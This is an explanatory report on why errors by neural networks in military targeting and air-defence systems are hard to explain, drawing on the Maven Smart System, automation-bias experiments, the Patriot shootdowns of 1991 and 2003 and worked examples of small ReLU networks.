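# Explaining errors of neural networks in safety-critical military systems

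## Where neural networks sit in military systems and how they go wrong

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Armed forces use neural networks in systems that pick out vehicles in drone video, steer munitions, merge reports from many sensors and summarise intelligence. Engineers call such systems safety-critical because a failure can kill or injure people. An output is erroneous when it is wrong about the world, wherever the fault lies. After a serious error, someone has to find out why it happened, and the fault may be in a component other than the network.

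### What a trained network computes

A computer holds a frame of video as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The network takes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, by custom a "neuron", multiplies every number it receives by a number of its own, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a fixed rule f to the sum:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

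The x's are the incoming numbers. The w's and the constant b are the weights, which are set during training. The result a is the neuron's activation, which the next layer uses as an input. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 1.5 and −2, a constant of zero, and a rule that turns negative sums into zero. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.2, the activation is 0.8. For inputs of 0.3 and 0.9, the sum is negative, so the activation is 0. The weights stay the same from one input to the next unless someone retrains the network, but the network computes new activations for each input and loses them afterward unless the system stores them.

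To train a neural network, people collect examples and label them with the correct answers. The training program compares the network's output with each label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, writes that a deep network has tens of millions of parameters and that labelling alone is often too much work to be feasible.

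In an invented example, a drone films a civilian lorry, and a classifier (a network that assigns an image to one of a set of categories) labels it a missile launcher with confidence 0.94. For simplicity, this classifier has only two categories. Its last layer gives "launcher" a score of 4.1 and "lorry" a score of 1.35, and a standard formula called the softmax turns these scores into shares of one: e^4.1 / (e^4.1 + e^1.35) ≈ 0.94. The formula uses only the scores, not any information about whether the label is correct. The confidence is well calibrated only if about 94 of every 100 labels given with this confidence are correct, which can be established only by comparing the labels with outcomes. Because the two shares must add up to one, the classifier would give even a picture of a barn some confidence of being a launcher.

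A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, does similar arithmetic on text instead of pixels. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, the software picks a fragment and adds it to the end, and the network runs again. A one-page intelligence summary takes several hundred such runs.

### The places networks occupy

Schraagen expects armed forces to add AI to systems they already have, and the best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, looks much like that. The company Palantir builds this software platform for the US Defense Department. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a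 single map. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around possible targets, and human analysts review the labels. From the same screen, a user can compare the available strike assets by distance, time and fuel, order a strike, and watch the result.

The platform is separate from the networks that feed it. According to CSIS, from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. A deputy secretary's memo of March 2026 put that office in charge of the whole platform. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office has since become the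 Super Intelligence Office, and that Pentagon spokespersons declined in November to confirm who directs the Maven programme. A wrong box on the map can therefore involve one organisation that built the model, another that supplied the screen and a third that is responsible for both.

The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In the same article, a second official says Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched, with roughly 20 people, a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff behind it in the Iraq war. With smaller staffs, fewer people are likely to look at any one target and be able to tell an investigator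 later what they saw.

Language models came to Maven later than vision models. They let analysts ask questions in plain English, search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* treats the language model as an add-on, since Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate such models. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September an under secretary of defense was saying that all Maven work had moved to other models months before, and that users were comparing ChatGPT with Grok. In October, Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon as a whole had replaced Anthropic's models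 (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general chatbot portal, in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An investigator comparing a Maven summary from January with one from October would be comparing the output of two different networks, though the interface was the same.

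In guidance, the network runs inside the weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses "last mile targeting" to describe a munition finding its own way to the target at the end of its flight, either because it has limited autonomy or because it has lost its link to the operator. Public evidence on this is thinner and older, since much of the detail is secret. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), which uses public data from 2019 to 2024, lists several loitering munitions (drones that circle before diving on a target) as deployed. They include the Turkish Kargu and the Russian Lancet, which reportedly selects targets with AI. Not all automatic weapons contain a network. Schraagen gives the examples of the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, short-range ship defences that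 select and engage targets by themselves without needing AI.

### Where the fault can lie

Between the lorry on the road and a strike on it, something can fail in at least five places.

Errors can start before the network runs, with faulty sensors or noisy data. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, puts these first in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, its step-by-step account of a fictional AI-assisted attack. Glare on the drone's lens might make the lorry's load look like a bright tube, and the classifier would then work as designed on a misleading picture. Text inputs can also be faulty. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios after removing or contradicting part of the intelligence in them. With contradictory intelligence at 40 per cent, the best model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale of decision quality. Anyone who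 saw only the poor recommendations would blame the model, although the researchers had spoiled its input. The model arguably shares the blame, because a sound system should notice contradictory reports and flag them. It is therefore hard to separate errors caused by bad input from errors caused by a network that handles bad input badly.

Maven checks possible targets against military databases, so an outdated entry can cause an error even when the sensors work perfectly. Such an entry apparently led to the 2026 Tomahawk missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, according to the preliminary inquiry cited by Defense One. In the lorry's case, a database might still list the yard it has just left as a launcher depot. The operator would then see that the video label and the database entry agree, and would treat this as confirmation even though both are wrong.

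A fault lies in the network itself when the input and the records are sound but the network still gives the wrong answer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. In a less obvious case they describe, developers train a system on data from many climates, including the tropics, but check and tune it only in temperate Europe, and its performance drops in the tropics. Schraagen adds that small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Gaps in the training data also count as faults in the network. As *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) observes, a system's behaviour reflects whatever its training data lacked, and by the time of the error those gaps act only through the weights.

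Next, software turns the network's output into something on a screen. If the display lags by a second, the box for a real launcher further up the road can appear over the lorry, even though the classifier was right. Displays also discard information. In the Airwars story, a program gives each resident a risk score from 1 to 10 and classes everyone who scores 7 or above as a member of the enemy army. The man at the centre of the story scores 7. His reviewer can open the evidence but has only three minutes to do so, and a category conveys much less doubt than a score that only just reached the threshold.

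Errors can also come from the person who acts on a network's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite other evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, where people fail to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong alert. In the study, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did a target-identification task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets showed less bias for or against the advice than a comparable sample of 702 members of the public. This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets were volunteers taking a twelve-minute survey for course credit, not making decisions in combat. The paper also cites an older review, which found that people make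 more of these errors with aids that are always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. If that holds in the field, operators are more likely to accept a rare mistake, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher, when the classifier is nearly always right. People also sometimes make the opposite error and reject a correct output because it came from a machine.

A screen may label a civilian lorry "missile launcher, 0.94" because of glare, a badly trained network or a misplaced bounding box, and the label does not show which. If the lorry is struck, an old database entry or a hasty operator could also be responsible, and several causes may have combined. Learning afterwards that the vehicle was a lorry shows that the output was wrong, but not why. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false, AI-assisted report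 about a Chinese ship's cargo that set US forces in motion. Here too, a reader could not have told from the report's wording alone where the mistake came in. The cause matters for the remedy, because retraining the classifier does not correct an out-of-date database.

### Three things people call an explanation

Schraagen uses a common definition of explainability, an AI system's ability to produce "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". This definition is loose enough to cover three quite different achievements.

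One way to investigate the error is to reproduce the output. An engineer feeds the recorded frame to the same version of the classifier and again gets "missile launcher, 0.94". This is useful because it shows that the frame and the network are together sufficient to produce the label, which rules out the display as its source. It does not show what about the frame led to the label.

An explanation can go further by naming the cause of the error. Suppose the rolled tarpaulin on the lorry's roof raised the launcher score, and the score collapses when the engineer edits the tarpaulin out of the picture. An explanation that cites the tarpaulin is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the output. One that cites the lorry's eight wheels could sound just as sensible to a soldier, since launchers often have eight wheels, but still be false.

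Third, an explanation can give a person grounds to act, which is what designers of decision-support systems usually mean by the term. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, requires every recommendation to carry a justification traceable to the data sources consulted, so that the decision-maker can accept or reject it under the rules of engagement. An operator can have excellent grounds to act without knowing what caused the classifier's output. If a second camera shows crates of fruit on the lorry, for example, that is reason enough to hold fire. A list of sources may also persuade the operator while leaving out what drove the recommendation, which is more dangerous.

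*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) found this kind of persuasion in an experiment where people judged possible cyber-intrusions on drones. They had either no explanation, a dashboard of explanations, or a chat interface that explained in words. The rate at which people agreed with the system rose from 0.74 without explanations to 0.86 with the dashboard and 0.89 with the chat. Accuracy also rose, from 0.62 to 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chat. But appropriate self-reliance, a measure of how far people rightly keep to their own judgement, fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat. Participants still rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard.

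## What operators, commanders and investigators need to know after an error

Suppose a ground patrol reports, an hour after the strike, that the lorry was civilian. By then the drone operator is looking at other vehicles that the same classifier has labelled. A commander has to decide whether to keep using the classifier overnight. An investigator will spend months on the case, and an engineer will eventually have to decide what to change. All four might ask why the classifier labelled the lorry a launcher, but most of their decisions depend on the answers to other questions.

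### Questions by role and time available

| Who asks, and how soon | Question | What suffices as an answer | Does it require knowing how the network computes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, seconds | Can I trust the next output? | A check by other means, or a warning that the conditions of the error still hold | No |
| Operator, seconds | Is the sensor sound? | A self-test, or a second sensor pointed at the same scene | No |
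| Commander, hours | Has this happened before? | A search of earlier error reports for the same label, place or weather | No |
| Commander, hours | Which other units run this version? | A current list of software versions by unit | No |
| Commander, hours | Under which conditions does it fail? | Error rates from tests, sorted by condition | Not for conditions that someone has tested |
| Commander, hours | Should I suspend it? | An estimate of the harm from further errors, set against the harm of doing without the system | No |
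| Investigator, months | What caused the harm? | A sequence of events backed by records, with tests of what would have prevented it | Only if the trail leads to the network |
| Investigator, months | Who knew what, and when? | Test reports, warnings, messages and testimony | No |
| Engineer, weeks to years | What should we change? | A cause specific enough to predict that the repair will work | Often, if the fault lies in the network |

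An error helps the operator judge how likely the next output is to be wrong. In an invented example, a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of vehicles in ordinary light and 40 per cent when low sun glares on the lens, and the operator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of glare. The chance that any one label is wrong is then 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 8.5 per cent. One known error raises the probability of glare to 0.04 / 0.085, about 47 per cent, and the chance that the next label is wrong to about 21 per cent. A second error in a row raises that chance to about 36 per cent. The operator can also check the sun's position and know at once whether the error rate is nearer 5 or 40 per cent. This requires no knowledge of the network's layers, but the operator must hear about the error, and in combat there may be no patrol to report it.

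A commander who consults test results needs to know whether the error rate is per image or per mission. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, give the example of a visual inspection system that misjudges 5 per cent of images. If each item takes 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Errors across thirty frames of one lorry would not be, since glare that spoils one frame probably spoils the next, but the error rate per mission would still differ from the rate per image.

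Because the weights stay fixed in service, a weakness remains in every copy of a version until someone replaces it. The commander can see how far the problem reaches from a list of the units running that version. The risk is harder to judge in conditions that nobody tested, because a network can be wrong with high confidence on inputs far from its training examples, as Stadelmann and colleagues warn. The best a commander can do in a few hours may be to compare the local terrain and weather with those in the training data.

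The investigator and the engineer are the most likely to need an account of the network itself. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations of single predictions from explanations that give insight into a model's training and how well it generalises. An investigator of one strike, who may have a legal duty to inquire, wants the first kind. The engineer needs both, because a repair that corrects only a single frame is of little use. If glare caused the error, a lens hood may do more good than retraining, but if the rolled tarpaulin on the roof caused it, the engineer needs pictures of lorries with tarpaulins.

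### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers faced most of these questions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although no neural network was involved. The US Army's Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Engineers had programmed the criteria the Patriot's computer used to classify tracks, so anyone with access to the software could look up why it had classified an object as a missile. Nobody can look up such criteria in a trained network. The case is useful because the people involved still lacked most of what they needed, even though the Patriot's rules were readable.

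On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

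The crew lacked much of the information that might have saved the aircraft. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world, not just the known Iraqi threat, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They could send the encrypted identification signal, Mode 4, but did not have the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used.

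The Tornado's crew lacked information too, because they did not know that their identification equipment had a fault. The fault was most likely a power failure, which the cockpit might not have displayed. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft that could not identify itself. The inquiry also judged that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

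An explanation of the computer's output would have told the Patriot crew that the track met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. This would have been faithful to how the computer classified the track, but would not have helped the crew recognise a Tornado. They would have benefited more from knowing that the criteria also fitted some friendly aircraft, so the symbol was weak evidence of a missile. People in the Army could have known this. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software and military accidents, cites the finding that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that operator training left it out.

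Commanders had to act before any inquiry could report. Air operations continued, and an American general told CNN, "We cannot afford a pause," according to PBS (2003). Patriot commanders looked for a way to keep the system running with an extra check. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led its later study of the shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* that batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could then select a target but not fire at it until someone returned a launcher to ready.

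The second shootdown happened under this arrangement, which commanders had adopted as a precaution after the first error. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As Hawley reconstructs it, the interceptor's own seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot was killed. To foresee this, the director needed to know what "ready" did in the current mode, which is a separate matter from how the computer classified the track.

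Afterwards the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask. The rule did no harm in this case, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy one. The Patriot's rules were legible, but the task force conceded in its public summary that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It did identify three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Air-defence units shared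 so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". And the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for a war with nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

Commanders need to know that a system with a low failure rate can still fail during a war. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, 41,000 flights allow up to 2.5 million encounters between a flight and a battery, though the real number must be lower because most flights cannot have passed every battery. A failure with a probability of one in a million could occur two or three times in a month of war, and an ordinary test programme would probably not catch it beforehand.

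The task force recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The British inquiry asked for research into how the Tornado's identification equipment failed. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry's work also recommended a radio check of every aircraft's equipment after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

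Nearly all of these remedies would make as much sense if a neural network had classified the tracks. The exception is the finding that the criteria were too broad, which the inquiry could see by reading them and comparing them with the known Iraqi threat. To find the same fault in a network, someone would have had to run many recorded flights through it and count how many friendly aircraft it classified as missiles.

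### How people treat a machine's advice

Hawley has come to doubt that operators can use the additional control the task force wants them to have. People are bad at staying alert through long uneventful hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and the general who requested his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control of AI-assisted targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

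*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They judged from details of an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. Except in a control condition without advice, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and was randomly right or wrong.

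Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. Among those who had advice from the algorithm, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. The modelled rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. A commander who orders a short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting of the algorithm. However, the switching rate measures automation bias only indirectly, because a switch can also correct a wrong answer.

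In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets the same task and compared them with members of the public from this earlier survey, matched in age and education. In their summary figures, cadets switched 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent. Their comparison by type of advice uses lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. On either count the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. Cadets also switched more often when the source was extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). For the public the rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

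The paper suggests that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. Another possible explanation is that the cadets needed the advice less because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and in the nine-country experiment people who did well in practice switched less. The cadets' respect for testing did not make the advice any better in this task, because its correctness was random. In service, that respect would be a good habit, provided that the tests resembled operational conditions.

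*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a harsher experiment. In two simulations, with 135 and 423 participants, people saw a brief series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to launch a drone strike on each one. An AI gave a random second opinion. The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that two-thirds of the participants let it influence them, although they knew that the AI could be wrong. According to UC Merced's own account, *Study*, first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and final choices about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance with two options. The general warning that an AI is fallible seems to have given people little protection. They had no way to check a particular answer, and the experimenters had deliberately made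 their memory of the images unreliable.

People who notice an error may then trust the system too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which distrust rose once a system had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on image classification, tried to prevent this by telling participants that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time and might occasionally miss an image that looked easy to a person. At that accuracy, ten independent outputs contain at least one error about 80 per cent of the time. The first error therefore gives an operator little new information, unless it reveals a condition that will cause errors in later outputs too.

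These findings fit the operator's row of the table fairly well. A person with another way to check the target has less need to judge the machine, while a person without one has to rely on its reputation, good or bad. But the evidence is thin on the most important points. Holbrook's participants never learned whether their choices were correct, so the experiment measured trust only before a known error. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI as limited. These experiments also gave people advice without reasons, so only other trials can show whether adding explanations improves decisions.

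### Causes that date from the design

An investigator who looks no further than the operator can get the cause wrong. In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

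Ding, however, writes that Aegis had the right altitudes, which showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. An engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. There is also evidence that the computer gave the airliner a new track number during the encounter. When the crew asked about the old number, the answer may have described a Navy aircraft coming in to land.

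The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the crew distrusted a correct output, they needed better training in when to rely on Aegis. If they misread the display, or got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft, more trust in the machine would not have helped. Ding's account seems stronger because it explains how trained people reported a descent that the data contradicted. The official investigation did not pursue that explanation. By Ding's count, its 153-page report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

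Ding argues more broadly that many military accidents begin with the way armed forces buy software. Under the usual waterfall method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users try it out near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. As a result, systems go into service with confusing displays, undiscovered weaknesses that only a user would notice, and problems that testers found but that were not fixed. According to one study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage.

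An earlier Patriot failure illustrates the last of these problems. In 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it no priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. An investigator would find that the specialists understood the fault and the crew knew how long the computer had been running, but no one connected the two facts in time. A warning to restart the computer regularly would have been enough to prevent the failure.

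Two older theories compete with Ding's. According to the first, "normal accidents" are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave no time to correct a mistake. The false missile track of 2003 fits this well. According to the second, organisations with experienced crews and a strong safety culture can run dangerous technology reliably. Patriot crews in 2003 were short of experience, which fits this theory too. Ding accepts both points but doubts that better crews would have made much difference, since the identification failures left crews too little time and information to overrule the computer.

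His evidence is limited because all of his cases are American, and only one is a success, compared with three accidents. In the successful case, the Kabul airlift of 2021, an Air Force team repaired its flight-planning software within 12 hours with the help of its users. A mistake there might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, which is serious but much less so than shooting down an airliner. The 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, supports him better. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but investigators later found that the touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely. When the Navy asked its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

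Hawley shares the criticism of waterfall purchasing and has a personal reason for it. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the Patriot's automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. That judgement partly reflects hindsight, and Hawley says that his field can foresee the kinds of errors much better than their number or timing. The Army changed its training afterwards and now teaches crews to query the system about its classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the same kinds of incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

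With a neural network, some of these early decisions are about data. Someone chose the pictures used to train the lorry's classifier, someone else decided which weather and terrain to test, and an official accepted the gaps. An investigator can find their names and reasons only if the project kept records.

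## Why the weights do not say why an output was produced

In 1991, the Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud because of a fault that engineers could trace to particular software instructions. The weights of the lorry's classifier contain everything the network learned, but an engineer who has all of them still cannot trace the classifier's error in the same way.

### The Patriot's clock

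The Patriot's computer counted the time since its last restart in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software needed the time in seconds, so it multiplied the count by 0.1. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that this conversion lost precision because the computer's registers held only 24 bits. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer cut them off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the shortened value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, the error in the clock time was

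360,000 s × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 s

A missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second covers 687 metres in that time. According to GAO, the computer misplaced the "range gate", the area of sky where the radar looked for the missile next, by this distance. The shift was 55 metres after eight hours and 137 metres after about 20 hours, when the radar would lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

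The rounding error alone does not explain the miss. Skeel points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both pulse times carry the same error, subtracting one from the other almost removes it. He found that programmers adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine, but had not called it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from a more accurate one, and the full error of a third of a second remained.

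This explanation identifies a quantity (elapsed time) and a place in the program, which is enough to work out the repair. GAO's reviewers confirmed the Army's account by examining the machine instructions responsible, then checked the correction by redoing the key calculations. The fault was first noticed in recordings rather than in the code. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and the recordings showed the range gate shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours. Engineers then used the readable code to work out why. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

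### A network small enough to work by hand

The program that runs a neural network is also readable, and an engineer could check every line after the lorry was misclassified and find nothing wrong. But the weights, which no programmer chose, determine what the program's arithmetic does with a picture.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that y is a launcher score, x₁ is the brightness of a vehicle's load and x₂ is the vehicle's length, with both inputs scaled from 0 to 1:

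h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The rule that turns negative sums into zero is usually called ReLU. For a long vehicle with a bright load, at (0.8, 1), the first neuron's activation is 0.8 and the second's is 0, so the score is 1.6. If glare raises the brightness to 0.9, the score rises to 1.8. For a short vehicle at (0.8, 0.1), the first activation is 0 and the second is 0.7, so the score is −0.7. The same glare lowers this score to −0.8.

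| Active neurons | Example input | Score | Formula in force | Raising x₁ by 0.01 changes the score by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (0.8, 1) | 1.6 | y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | +0.02 |
| Second only | (0.8, 0.1) | −0.7 | y = x₂ − x₁ | −0.01 |
| Both | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | y = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 | +0.01 |
| Neither | (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

An investigator who suspects glare wants to know whether brightness raises the score, but cannot learn this from any single weight. Both neurons give brightness a weight of 1 in every row of the table. The effect of brightness depends on which neurons are active, and that depends on both brightness and the vehicle's length.

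A person can understand a two-neuron network completely by writing out its four formulas, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Many of these can never occur, but an image classifier has far more than thirty neurons, and its list of formulas would still be too long for anyone to read.

The network is easier to describe near one particular input. Unless that input lies exactly on a boundary between formulas, the network follows a single formula for all inputs close enough to it, and a computer can work out that formula exactly. But for a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the formula has 150,528 coefficients, three for each pixel. It may also stop applying if someone makes more than a slight change to the image, such as editing out a tarpaulin.

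### Different weights, same function

Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

h₁ = ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

y = 0.2h₁ − h₂

At (0.8, 1) the first neuron's activation is now 8 instead of 0.8, but the score is still 1.6, and the two versions agree on every other input too. Anyone who took large weights to be important would draw different conclusions from two networks that behave identically. Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. In a layer of 100 neurons, reordering alone gives about 10¹⁵⁸ arrangements that compute the same function.

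Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that rescaling and reordering are essentially the only transformations that leave the function unchanged in several common designs, including the convolutional networks widely used on images. The result covers a broad class of mathematically regular transformations, each applied to all possible settings of the weights. The small network above has nine parameters, counting two constants that happen to be zero. Each neuron's arbitrary scale reduces the count by one, so seven independent numbers determine the function.

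Language models have more of this freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes it for attention, the component that relates fragments of a text to one another. Attention multiplies two tables of weights, so an engineer can transform one table by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the other. If each table has 64 columns, the matrix contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which the engineer can choose without changing any output.

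Engineers can work around this redundancy by agreeing on a convention, such as scaling each neuron's incoming weights to the same total length, and by studying the product of the two attention tables instead of each table separately. The rescaling argument shows only that a weight's size means little by itself. Even after these steps, each weight would still take part in recognising many different things.

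### How a network stores what it has learned

The simplest way for a network to represent objects is to use one neuron for launchers, another for lorries and so on. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and contrast it with a distributed one, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A pattern that is not active exists nowhere in the network. The connections can re-create it, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so no single place in the network holds a particular one.

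Training stores a new item by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. The changes add up for that item and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones, but they do not cancel out for similar items, because similar items have similar patterns. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also assign a higher probability to gorillas liking them. Designers could prevent this by giving every item a completely separate pattern, but the network would then lose its ability to generalise.

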